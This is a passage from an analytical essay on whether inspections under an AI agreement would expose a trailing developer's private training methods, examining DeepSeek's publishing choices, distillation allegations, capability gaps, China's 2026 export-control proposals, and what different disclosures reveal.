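The leader already knows any method that a trailing developer copied from it. If DeepSeek got most of its efficiency by copying American companies, an inspection would mostly reveal ideas those companies already had.

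### Outsiders see only one side's methods

Outsiders can't compare the two groups' methods directly, because the leaders publish so little. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release nothing as detailed about their best models as DeepSeek's reports. An outsider who reads about latent attention in a DeepSeek report and finds nothing like it from OpenAI can't tell whether OpenAI lacks the method, has it, or has something better. Trailing developers' methods therefore tend to look more exclusive than they are.

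Senior figures at leading developers have said that DeepSeek's methods were less surprising than they seemed. In January 2025 Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI, congratulated DeepSeek on R1 and wrote that it had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. In an essay published the same month, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described V3 as an expected point on an existing curve of falling costs. He wrote that it came close to American models seven to ten months older and cost a good deal less, though the saving was far smaller than people were claiming.

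Chen and Amodei both had reasons to play DeepSeek down. Its success had just caused a sharp fall in American technology shares, and Amodei's essay argued for stricter export controls, which are easier to defend if DeepSeek did nothing remarkable. Still, the dates support part of Chen's claim, because OpenAI had o1 four months before R1 appeared and so already had a way to train reasoning models. Nobody outside the company can say whether its method was as efficient as GRPO.

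By contrast, mtslive writes in *America First* that Chinese laboratories pioneered several techniques now central to American models, but does not name them. If this is right, the leaders lacked those techniques at some point.

Leaders can hide their best models as well as their methods. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief AI scientist, warned in January 2026 that the gap with the United States might be widening, because American companies have many unreleased models. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Selected organizations got access on 7 April, but the public got a model of that class, Fable 5, only in June. For more than three months, anyone who compared public models underestimated the leader and so overestimated the trailing developers' relative efficiency.

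### How distillation passes for efficiency

Distillation also makes a trailing developer's methods look better than they are. Suppose a leader spends 100 units of compute on a model, and a trailing developer matches it with 15 units plus a large set of answers from the leader's model. Without those answers, the trailing developer would have needed 60 units. Its methods are therefore about 1.7 times as efficient as the leader's, and the answers account for the remaining factor of 4. An observer who knows only the two compute totals will attribute the full factor of about 6.7 to the trailing developer's methods.

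After disclosure, the leader could adopt the methods and gain the factor of 1.7. It could not use the other factor to improve its best model, because it has no stronger model to learn from. A developer in this position therefore has much less to lose from an inspection than its results suggest, though it may have other reasons to keep its training data private.

American companies say that their Chinese rivals distil on a large scale. In February 2026 OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek had used unauthorized distillation to improve its models, according to Semafor's *US firms accused Chinese rivals of training their AIs using American models* (2026). Anthropic made accusations in February and June. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from an American group that campaigns to protect the country's technological lead, lists the number of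 exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributes to each company:

- Alibaba: at least 28.8 million
- MiniMax: at least 13 million
- Moonshot: at least 3.4 million
- DeepSeek: 150,000

Anthropic says the companies used about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. SCSP notes that these are Anthropic's own allegations and that nobody has independently verified the counts. DeepSeek answered an earlier form of the charge in 2025, when it told the reviewers of its R1 paper that the model had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It accepted that its training data would have included AI-written text from the web.

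DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are only about 0.3% of the total. At 10,000 tokens each, which Epoch AI assumes for MiniMax, they come to 1.5 billion tokens, while DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion. A small amount of data can still matter, since DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens to pass on much of R1's reasoning to smaller models. But the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thinks DeepSeek probably used these few samples to start off an internal model or run a small experiment. The Claude figures are therefore much stronger evidence that distillation helped Alibaba or MiniMax than that it explains DeepSeek's results. OpenAI's accusation concerns other models, and Semafor's report of it gives no amount.

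### How much distillation is worth

Epoch AI estimates that distillation can make training several times as compute-efficient, though it calls the evidence patchy. The results vary a lot by subject. DeepSeek trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs, and ordinary models need several times as much pre-training compute to match their scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. On MATH, a set of competition problems, ordinary models need at least a hundred times as much.

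Savings across many subjects are smaller. Olmo 3, an open American model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats the factor of six as an upper limit on the savings from distillation. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini may have several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet people comparing the two preferred the larger model only about 56% of the time. But the small models do worse on tests of factual knowledge, and developers can tune a distilled model to do well on a few well-known benchmarks without making it generally good.

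Smaller students also gain less. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems on AIME, an American mathematics competition. A student with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6%, one with 7 billion solved 55.5%, and one with 1.5 billion solved 28.9%.

People who train models say that distillation matters less than it used to. Lambert explains that developers use a stronger model's answers mainly at the start of refinement, to begin training their own model to reason. A long process of data filtering and reinforcement learning follows. He argues that using the best American models to grade answers in that process would be too expensive, and that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), written from inside the AI company Zyphra, also attributes the biggest improvements to reinforcement learning. It suggests that Chinese laboratories probably distil mostly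 because doing so is far cheaper than paying human experts for examples. Zyphra also distils for this reason, so its view is informed but hardly neutral.

Distillation remains most useful where a developer is weakest. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that a lab with no training pipeline for some skill can improve massively by distilling data from the model that is best at it. Tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, think distillation's influence on Chinese models is plausibly significant. They group it with smuggled chips, espionage and other help from the United States, and separate this help from what China can produce with its own compute, talent and data. Nobody has measured how much each part contributes.

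Epoch AI concludes that a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't catch up through efficiency. Invention gives the trailing developer no clear advantage, and copying helps both sides. Distillation does favour the trailing developer, but it probably narrows the gap several-fold without closing it. Epoch AI holds this view tentatively and says another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could change it.

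### How far behind are the trailing models?

Methods that fully made up for the missing chips would leave no gap in capability. One measure of that gap is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results on a single scale. Every leading model on it since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. According to SCSP's reading of the index, the gap narrowed to a low of about 3 points when R1 appeared in January 2025 and was back to about 9 by November 2025.

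The gap was fairly small in the first half of 2026. DeepSeek put V4-Pro three to six months behind the best models on reasoning. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, had lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat leading American models on many of the benchmarks Moonshot chose to report. Scaling01, a pseudonymous analyst, estimated that K3 matched the level American leaders had reached 4.4 to 5.3 months earlier. That estimate used a preliminary index score of 155.5 for K3. SCSP later put K3 at 158 and Fable 5 at 163, and the higher K3 score would make the lag shorter.

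These figures measure how long ago the leader was as good as the trailing developer is now. The trailing developer may take longer than that to reach the leader's current level. Scaling01 extrapolated the trends for Moonshot and Z.ai and found that the two companies would match Mythos Preview between eight and nine months after its April release. The trend for Chinese models as a whole gave 11 months.

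Estimates of the gap in autumn 2026 conflict. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a performance gap of only about 3%, the lowest on record. That month, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, found that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months.

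Much of the conflict comes from the choice of tests. At the end of October, the testing company Artificial Analysis revised its index, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more private questions. Qi (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?"), reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth in the world on the old version and 12th on the new one, where it scored 47, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62 for the top models from OpenAI and Google. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives a smaller gap on the same index, 11 to 12 points. Either way, the trailing models did worse once the tests were harder to prepare for, which suggests that the older benchmarks had made them look closer to the leaders than they were.

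Such lags allow a rough estimate of how productively a trailing developer uses its compute. Suppose the compute for the largest models grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, so the leader's effective compute grows 15-fold a year. A developer seven months behind then has about a fifth of the leader's effective compute (15 to the power of 7/12 is 4.9). If it has a tenth of the leader's physical compute, that compute must, for whatever reason, be about twice as productive as the leader's. With a lag of four months, it must be about four times as productive.

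Neither factor is close to ten, and both fall within Epoch AI's "several-fold" range for distillation. Both are also sensitive to the assumptions. The trailing developer's advantage almost disappears if the leader's unreleased models add three months to the seven-month lag. It also disappears if the lag stays at seven months but methods improve tenfold a year, as Ho now guesses. So the evidence is consistent with the trailing developer's methods being no better overall than the leader's. But two equally efficient developers can use different methods, in which case each could still learn from the other.

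## Why does a trailing developer publish its methods?

Outsiders know about DualPipe, latent attention and GRPO because DeepSeek explained them in its own papers, which researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can read. An inspector can't leak published methods, so DeepSeek, the main example of a trailing developer with methods to lose, seems to count against the argument that inspection puts such methods at risk. If good methods help DeepSeek stay near the leaders, why does it publish them?

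The objection is right about the methods DeepSeek has already published, and being forced to disclose them would do it no further harm. How much it could still lose depends on what it has kept secret.

### What DeepSeek releases and what it keeps

DeepSeek releases the weights of its main models, with technical reports that describe their architecture. It released V4 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model (ChinaTalk, *DeepSeek V4*, 2026). DeepSeek also publishes working software. Over one week in February 2025 it released DualPipe, its FP8 arithmetic routines and several other parts of its training and serving systems. In early December 2026 it added DeepInfer, the code it uses to run V4.1-Flash for its customers. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that the release covers kernels (the small programs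 that do the arithmetic on a chip), communication, memory management and task scheduling.

DeepSeek keeps back a good deal:

- its training data, including the practice tasks that it credits for V4.1-Flash's gains in refinement
- its full training code, of which the published packages are only pieces
- most of its failed experiments
- its total compute, since even the V3 cost table left out earlier research
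- for V4, the chips and chip-hours of the main training run

DeepSeek's R1 paper described two approaches that had not worked, but a bigger failure came out through the press. ChinaTalk cites the Chinese news outlet 36Kr, whose sources said that DeepSeek had a fairly serious training failure in mid-2025, when it was adapting to different chips and its staff disagreed about the direction of training. ChinaTalk thinks the failure probably delayed V4 by months, and concludes that DeepSeek still trained V4 on Nvidia chips. Another company planning to train on Huawei's chips would learn more from a full account of that failure than from many of the methods DeepSeek has published.

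### Liang's case for openness

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, gave his reasons in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet Waves. He said that closed source gives a company only a temporary lead when technology is changing fast, and that even OpenAI's secrecy had not stopped others from catching up. He saw DeepSeek's team as its lasting advantage and thought the company loses little by publishing. He also wanted China to contribute to shared technology "instead of freeriding" on Western work.

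OpenAI's reasoning models fit the first claim, since OpenAI kept o1's methods private and DeepSeek still released R1 four months later. But a temporary lead can be worth something. If methods become three times as efficient each year, the inventor's methods are about 1.4 times as efficient as those of a developer that learns everything four months late (3 to the power of 4/12). If they improve tenfold a year, as Ho now guesses, the factor is about 2.2. Both figures are upper limits, because they assume that one developer invents every improvement. For a company with a tenth of the leader's compute, that is a modest advantage, and Liang could reasonably decide that openness is worth more.

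His argument is strongest for ideas customers can see, such as long reasoning. A better way to filter data or keep a large training run stable is harder to spot, so the owner might keep it private for much longer than four months. DeepSeek also publishes least about these methods.

The claim about the team has not held up well. ChinaTalk cites a count by the Shanghai news site The Paper, which found that DeepSeek had lost core contributors to Tencent, ByteDance, Xiaomi and the self-driving company DeepRoute.ai. They had worked on base models, agents, text recognition and models that handle images. People who leave take unpublished know-how with them, though these people took it to other Chinese companies.

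### What DeepSeek gets in return

Liang also said that engineers take pride in seeing others follow their work. Openness therefore probably helps DeepSeek hire researchers who want credit for their ideas, since the leading American companies now rarely let researchers publish theirs. But openness hasn't been enough to keep them, and according to 36Kr, DeepSeek began looking for outside investors in April 2026 partly because it needed money to retain and recruit top staff.

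DeepSeek's reputation helped it attract investors. ChinaTalk calls it China's national champion in language models, and 36Kr credits its open research culture with changing how other laboratories manage their people. In the spring Liang reportedly turned down a large company that wanted a 20% stake. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that DeepSeek raised $15 billion in October from Tencent and the battery maker CATL. Investors wanted to put in large sums even though DeepSeek had not built much of a business. It is unclear how much of their interest came from its publishing and how much from the quality of its models.

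Openness has brought users more reliably than revenue. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) attributes the spread of Chinese models abroad since R1 to low prices and improving capabilities. Open weights help keep prices low, because any cloud company can download the model and compete to run it. The same competition limits what DeepSeek can earn. ChinaTalk recounts that between V3 and V4, ByteDance's Doubao became the most downloaded chatbot in China, and MiniMax and Z.ai went public, while DeepSeek was slow to decide that it needed revenue.

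Outside improvements give DeepSeek less reason to publish than they seem to. V4 uses Muon and builds on hyper-connections, both invented elsewhere, but DeepSeek could have used them without publishing anything. Publishing helps in this way only if outsiders improve DeepSeek's own methods and then share the result. Baidu, for example, has released a model for turning images into vector graphics that it built on DeepSeek's text-recognition model. It is harder to tell whether this happens often enough to outweigh what DeepSeek gives up by publishing.

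The clearest business reason is that publishing can encourage more people to write and test software for Huawei's chips, which makes the chips more useful. DeepSeek needs them because it can't buy all the Nvidia chips it wants. When it launched V4, DeepSeek said that a shortage of high-end compute was limiting the service for V4-Pro, and that it expected to cut the price sharply once Huawei shipped its Ascend 950 systems in volume. It wrote much of V4's low-level code in TileLang, a language whose code can be compiled for different makers' chips. By December, DeepSeek was running substantial traffic on the Ascend 950. TechNode reported a two-hour sample in which requests averaged about 98,000 tokens and the model wrote about 138 tokens per second for each user, though most of the input came from a cache.

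By publishing that code, DeepSeek makes Huawei's chips more attractive to other buyers, and it may get fixes and further software in return. American rivals gain fairly little, since a company with Nvidia chips has no use for tuning specific to Ascend. But DeepInfer also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so the release is of some use to them too.

### Choosing what to publish

All of these motives concern particular releases, and DeepSeek decides on each release separately. That limits what its openness can tell us.

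Suppose a company has three private methods. Keeping them secret is worth 1, 2 and 10 units to it, and publishing any one of them brings 3 units in recruits and goodwill. It will publish the first two and hide the third. The two papers show only that the company valued secrecy at less than 3 units for those methods, so an outsider who reads them shouldn't conclude that it cares little for secrecy in general. An inspector with full access would also see the third method, and the company would lose the 10 units that keeping it secret was worth.

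So DeepSeek's papers are good evidence that the methods in them were worth more to it published than hidden. They are no evidence that the unpublished part is worthless. If anything, a company that chooses sensibly will hold back the things it would most regret losing. (It may also hold things back for duller reasons. Training data can bring copyright trouble, and cleaning up internal code for strangers takes engineers' time.)

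A company usually publishes a method after finishing a model that uses it. DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash in September 2026 and, in December, its production code for running the model. An inspector who watched a training run would see methods before the model existed. If a leading developer learned of them then, it could have its own version ready at about the same time. Compelled disclosure can therefore hurt a company even when it intends to publish the methods.

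A confidential inspection would not give DeepSeek the benefits of publishing a paper, which brings its authors credit and Huawei more software. But it would reveal the methods to far fewer people if the inspector kept them secret. DeepSeek would lose most if the inspector told only the leading developer, because its strongest rival would then be the only one to gain.

DeepSeek's silence about V4's chips suggests a risk of disclosure that has little to do with methods. DeepSeek could safely name the H800 in its V3 report because the chip complied with the American export rules in force when Nvidia sold it. ChinaTalk says that other Chinese laboratories rely on smuggled chips and on Nvidia chips that they rent abroad. Such a company might be more reluctant to list its hardware honestly than to describe its attention mechanism in full, since the list could lead to sanctions or cut off its supply.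 DeepSeek hasn't said why it left the chips out of its V4 report, and embarrassment at still needing Nvidia would explain the omission equally well.

### Other laboratories are closing their models

DeepSeek's openness is also becoming less typical of Chinese laboratories. ChinaTalk describes V4's open release as an exception to their recent move away from open source. Alibaba, long China's most prolific publisher of open weights, had already withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max, its flagship model of September 2025, and sold access instead.

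ChinaTalk's explanation is that Chinese developers lack investment. It reports that investors from the Gulf states have put about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI but only about $100 million into MiniMax and Zhipu. Masayoshi Son, the head of SoftBank, has put nearly $100 billion into OpenAI and nothing into Chinese developers. A company without enough investment has to rely on revenue from customers, and it loses customers if anyone can download its best model and sell it for less. A member of Alibaba's Qwen team told 36Kr that the best years for developing AI without a profit were over. ChinaTalk doubts that the Chinese government will pay the billions needed to keep the laboratories open.

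Some AI developers still release their models openly. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, for example, was available to download in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

Closed weights protect sales, mostly from cloud companies and domestic competitors. They don't show that Alibaba has training methods that OpenAI lacks. A company can sell access to a model and still publish a paper on how it works. But a laboratory that no longer releases its weights has less reason to explain them, and fewer outsiders can check or improve its methods. If commercial pressure leads Chinese developers to publish less about training, they will have more to lose from compelled disclosure than DeepSeek's record suggests. DeepSeek may also publish less now that it reportedly has outside investors.

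### The government's interest

The Chinese government could want DeepSeek to be more open than DeepSeek itself wants to be, or less, because publication also affects other companies. When Z.ai adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention, a competitor got a good method for free, which is a gain for the government even though it may be a loss for DeepSeek. The government must also weigh the benefit to American companies, which DeepSeek might accept in return for recruits and prestige.

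Its first detailed answer came on 16 October 2026. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed to add 40 technologies to the country's list of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Of these, 23 concern AI: large models, agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), computing clusters and information processing. The proposed bans include

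- AI-driven generation of malicious code
- large models trained on "core data", the category that Chinese law treats as most sensitive
- agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work.

The proposed licence requirements would apply to, among other things, AI-assisted searches for software vulnerabilities, models trained on the less sensitive category of "important data", agents above a set level of performance, some AI chip designs and high-speed links for large clusters.

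Models can also need a licence because of their size or capability. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) ("China restricts or bans exports of 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power") gives a limit of 2 trillion parameters. Stan adds two criteria from Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV: more than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, or capability in the global top ten.

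V4-Pro would fall below both numerical limits, with 1.6 trillion parameters and a main training run of roughly a tenth of 10²⁶ FLOP. The capability criterion could still cover a model that efficient training keeps under those limits, but a model's ranking depends heavily on the test used. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, dropped out of the top ten when Artificial Analysis revised its index.

The draft exempts technology that has already entered the public domain through open source or academic papers. New open-source releases would get an automatic licence, and companies could in effect export as soon as they report, according to a ministry spokesperson quoted by Xinhua, the state news agency. Installing a restricted model on computers abroad would count as an export, with easier terms if the developer uses its own cloud, but selling access to the model through an app or a programming interface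 would not.

In the ministry's Q&A, printed by the news site Ifeng, the spokesperson added that the controls do not cover products made with a listed technology, and that the ministries will remove outdated technologies from the list. The controls therefore apply mainly to know-how that is still advanced and unpublished, which is also the kind a trailing developer would mind disclosing.

The public could comment on the policy until 15 November, but one part took effect on 16 October. Since then, companies have had to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology, license it for use abroad or let a foreign owner take control of it. This requirement lasts until a final list takes effect. Yuyuan Tantian reported within a week that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained the right to release models openly and license them overseas. Stan notes that neither company immediately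 answered Reuters' questions about it.

The ministry presents the controls as protection against misuse and loss of control. That explanation fits the ban on malicious code better than it fits the limits on chip design and cluster links. Experts quoted in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, speak more openly about keeping core technology from leaving the country. One of them, the trade scholar Cui Fan, says updating the list can prevent foreigners from "cherry-picking" advanced Chinese technologies.

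There were earlier signs of the same concern. In July 2026, according to AsiaOne, Reuters reported that officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to restrict overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travel to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information.

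Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the outflow, but isn't doing so now. The automatic licences support the view that it isn't doing so now. So far the government seems to think that China gains more than it loses when DeepSeek publishes. But officials can later refuse the licences they now grant automatically, and companies now have to tell them what they plan to export and to whom.

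This could affect an inspection agreement, because foreign inspectors who copied DeepSeek's training code would be taking unpublished Chinese technology abroad. The registration rules don't cover inspections, but the ministry can add other kinds of transfer by notice. If it added inspections, DeepSeek would have to involve the government before letting inspectors in, even if the company didn't mind showing its methods.

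## What does each kind of disclosure give away?

An inspector who counts DeepSeek's chips learns much less about its training than one who reads its code. The third premise, that disclosure would reveal a trailing developer's private methods, therefore depends on what an agreement requires developers to disclose. The six possible requirements below start with information that outsiders can already partly see.

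| What the developer discloses | What a capable rival learns | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and power use | The most compute the developer could have used | How much of it went into training |
| Total training compute | The size of the run and, with test scores, a rough idea of efficiency | The reasons for the efficiency |
| Test access | What the model can do, how fast it answers, some hints of its design | Most of the design and nearly all of the training |
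| Weights and architecture | The full design of the finished model | Data, training settings, failed attempts |
| Training code, settings and logs | How to repeat the run, and where it went wrong | Earlier experiments, and the reasons for many choices |
| Interviews with staff | Which methods mattered, and what the developer plans next | Whatever the interviewer doesn't ask or the staff won't tell |

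The order is only approximate. An interview about chip-hours gives away less than a set of weights does.

### From chips to staff

A chip count sets an upper limit on a developer's compute, but it doesn't show whether the chips trained a model, served customers or sat idle. A rival learns more if the developer also discloses the total compute and length of a training run. DeepSeek's V3 took 2.664 million chip-hours and, by the usual formula, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or roughly 340 trillion useful operations per chip per second. A rival with similar chips can compare that with its own figure. If DeepSeek's is higher, the rival knows that DeepSeek has a better way of keeping its chips busy, but can't tell from the figure that DeepSeek used DualPipe and 8-bit numbers.

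Test access gives away little that a paying customer can't already get. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a rival could infer part of a model's architecture from its benchmark results, outputs and response times. Unlimited access is riskier, partly because the tester can collect answers for distillation. Fast Company Middle East reports an allegation that someone prompted Google's Gemini more than 100,000 times to find out what makes it work so well. An inspector with a fixed set of test questions would need far fewer answers.

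The weights reveal more, because nobody can run a model without knowing its design. Anyone with V3's weights can see how many experts each layer has, how latent attention compresses the cache, and which numbers V3 adds to the experts' scores to balance the load. But they can't see the rule that adjusted those numbers by 0.001 after every training step. DualPipe leaves no trace in the weights either, since it changes only the order in which the chips work. For a developer that already releases open weights, this kind of disclosure gives away nothing new.

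Training code and settings fill most of the remaining gap, and an attempt to repeat one of DeepSeek's experiments gives some idea of their value. DeepSeek had used reinforcement learning to teach Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B to reason, and the model reached 47% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. DeepSeek published the equations for its reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, but not its full training code or data. *DAPO* (2025) reports that when researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong trained the same model with plain GRPO, it reached only 30%.

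One of several problems the team found was that the model's answers to a question became nearly identical, so it stopped trying new approaches. The cause was a limit on how far a single update can raise the probability of a token. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while one at 90% can rise all the way to 100%. Unusual ideas therefore become more likely only very slowly. The team raised the limit to 28% for increases and left it at 20% for decreases.

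They added their fixes one at a time:

| Change | Score on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| Ignore answers cut off for length, instead of marking them wrong | 36% |
| Raise the upper limit to 28% | 38% |
| Penalise overlong answers gradually | 41% |
| Weight every token equally, instead of every answer | 42% |
| Replace groups in which all answers are right or all are wrong | 50% |

The final version beat DeepSeek's score in half as many training steps. *DAPO* shows that the published equations were not enough to match DeepSeek's result, but not that DeepSeek used the same fixes. It also shows that the missing pieces can be small. The 28% limit is one number in a settings file, and an inspector could memorise it.

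Interviews can reveal even more. The code for a training run may have tens of thousands of lines, most of them routine, but a researcher can explain in a sentence which idea mattered. Researchers also remember failed experiments that never reached the final code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts who rated human intelligence threats, such as a spy recruiting an employee, as highly feasible even for attackers with few resources. AI companies also worry about losing secrets through their staff. Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* mentions a trade-secrets lawsuit in which xAI accuses OpenAI of poaching its employees.

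### What a rival can infer from two numbers

Total training compute and a test score together let a rival estimate a developer's algorithmic efficiency, though each looks harmless by itself. Suppose a developer says it trained a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, and the model's score matches that of a model that took a rival 5 × 10²⁵. The rival can infer that the developer gets five times as much from its compute. It can't tell whether the cause is a better architecture, cleaner data, training on a stronger model's answers or training for the test.

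The rival should first allow for the age of its own model. If it trained that model a year earlier, and methods across the field improve threefold a year, ordinary progress accounts for a factor of 3. That leaves a factor of less than 1.7 for anything specific to the developer.

Outsiders already make this kind of inference. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did so for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated each model's training compute from its parameters and training tokens, then fitted an equation to its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning:

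log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The period effect measures progress that all developers share. The developer effect measures how much better a company's models do than small developers' models with the same compute and release date. Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, so a developer effect of d is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10 to the power of d/0.79. DeepSeek's effect was 0.28, equivalent to 2.3 times as much compute, and Microsoft's was 1.41, equivalent to about 60 times as much.

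DeepSeek's factor was the lowest of the ten major developers in the study, and its margin of error includes no advantage at all. This is surprising for a company famous for efficiency. The result may reflect the study's method more than DeepSeek's efficiency, since the study left out reasoning models such as R1 and relied on outside estimates of compute for many of the large closed models.

The developer effect also combines everything that sets a company apart, including its data, its engineering and any teacher models. Efficiency varied widely even among models from the same company. After accounting for developer, date and compute, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. A fivefold gap between two models is therefore weak evidence that one company has better methods than the other.

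Distillation can produce such a gap without any new method. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes two reasoning models that DeepSeek made from Qwen2.5-32B. The one trained with large-scale reinforcement learning reached 47% on AIME, while the one trained on R1's answers reached 72.6%. The extra points came from R1, not from a more efficient training method.

Tuning a model to the tests is just as misleading. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 models on two benchmarks, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics). At equal compute, models trained after November 2023 scored on average 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones, so developers seemed to have learned to use compute much better.

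The researchers then gave every model the same additional training on similar questions, and the gap shrank to half a point on both tests, so the newer models' advantage had come mostly from this kind of training. As a check, they gave the training to copies of the older models and recreated gaps of about 9 and 22 points.

A suspicious rival could run the same test on a developer's model, but only if it had the weights or permission to train the model further. Each additional disclosure makes the earlier ones easier to interpret. A rival that has only a compute total and a score can't separate better methods from practice. If it also has the weights, it can remove much of the effect of practice and check whether the architecture explains the remaining advantage. If it doesn't, the data is the more likely cause.

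DeepSeek would give away little by declaring its total compute, since anyone can already estimate it from the company's reports, whereas a leader such as OpenAI or Anthropic would be revealing something new.

### Which methods are easiest to give away?

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues provide a way to think about individual methods. They define algorithmic insights as the novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. The definition includes ways of cleaning data but excludes the raw data and the weights. They list six properties, of which the first four affect how easily an insight leaks and the other two how much a rival would want it:

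- size: how much information it takes to convey the insight
- access: how many people need it for their work
- medium: where it exists, such as in code, documents or memory
- observability: whether outsiders can detect it from the product
- transferability: how well it works on other models and hardware
- shelf life: how long it stays useful and exclusive.

Here is how three kinds of method might compare. The ratings are rough judgements and don't come from the RAND study.

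| Property | Latent attention | A data-cleaning recipe | A large training codebase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | A few equations | A few pages of rules | Tens of thousands of lines |
| Access | Model designers and the engineers who run the model | The data team | Many engineers, each for a part |
| Medium | Papers, code and weights | Scripts, documents and memory | Company servers |
| Observability | Plain to anyone with the weights | Almost none | Almost none |
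| Transferability | High | High, given similar raw data | Low if written for particular chips |
| Shelf life | Over as a secret, since DeepSeek published it | Possibly years | Short, as hardware and models change |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect. The attention mechanism behind the transformer changed the whole field, yet it is simple enough to explain in a conversation at a party. The central idea of latent attention also fits in one sentence: store one short vector per token and rebuild the keys and values from it. A good engineering team could work out much of the rest.

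Nobody can pass on the codebase in conversation, and a rival that obtained all of it might find that much of the code works only on the hardware it was written for. It is the largest of the three disclosures, but it may well be the least useful to a rival. So the amount of material that inspectors see is a poor guide to what the developer loses.

The data recipe is probably what a trailing developer should worry about most. It would survive the release of the weights, because a finished model doesn't come with a record of which documents its developer threw away. But it is short enough for an inspector to remember and useful for almost any model. Like DeepSeek, open-weight developers in general keep their data mixes private, according to Buck, in *How useful is the information you get*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research. (Buck doubts that these secrets matter much, though he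 is writing about what outsiders need to know to make AI safe, and a competitor would value them differently.)

A stolen method can also be worth more than stolen weights. Weights give the thief one model to use immediately, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. A leader that already has a stronger model may be interested in a trailing developer's weights mainly for the methods they reveal.

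### Knowing that something is possible

Even without disclosure, one developer's success makes copying easier, because a team that knows a problem has a solution can keep going after dead ends that might otherwise have made it give up.

AlphaFold 2 is a well-documented case. Google DeepMind's system predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, and in late 2020 it won the protein-structure prediction competition CASP14 by a wide margin. DeepMind did not publish the method at the time, but it described five general features at the CASP14 conference. For example, the network used attention to relate distant parts of the sequence, and DeepMind trained the whole network together, from the sequence to the final coordinates.

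A team led from the University of Washington tried to build something similar. In *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021) describe trying different combinations of the five features. Their first success was a network with two tracks, one for the sequence and one for the distances between its parts. It did considerably better than their earlier system, which had come second to AlphaFold 2 at CASP14. They then added a third track for the coordinates, their own idea, and called the result RoseTTAFold.

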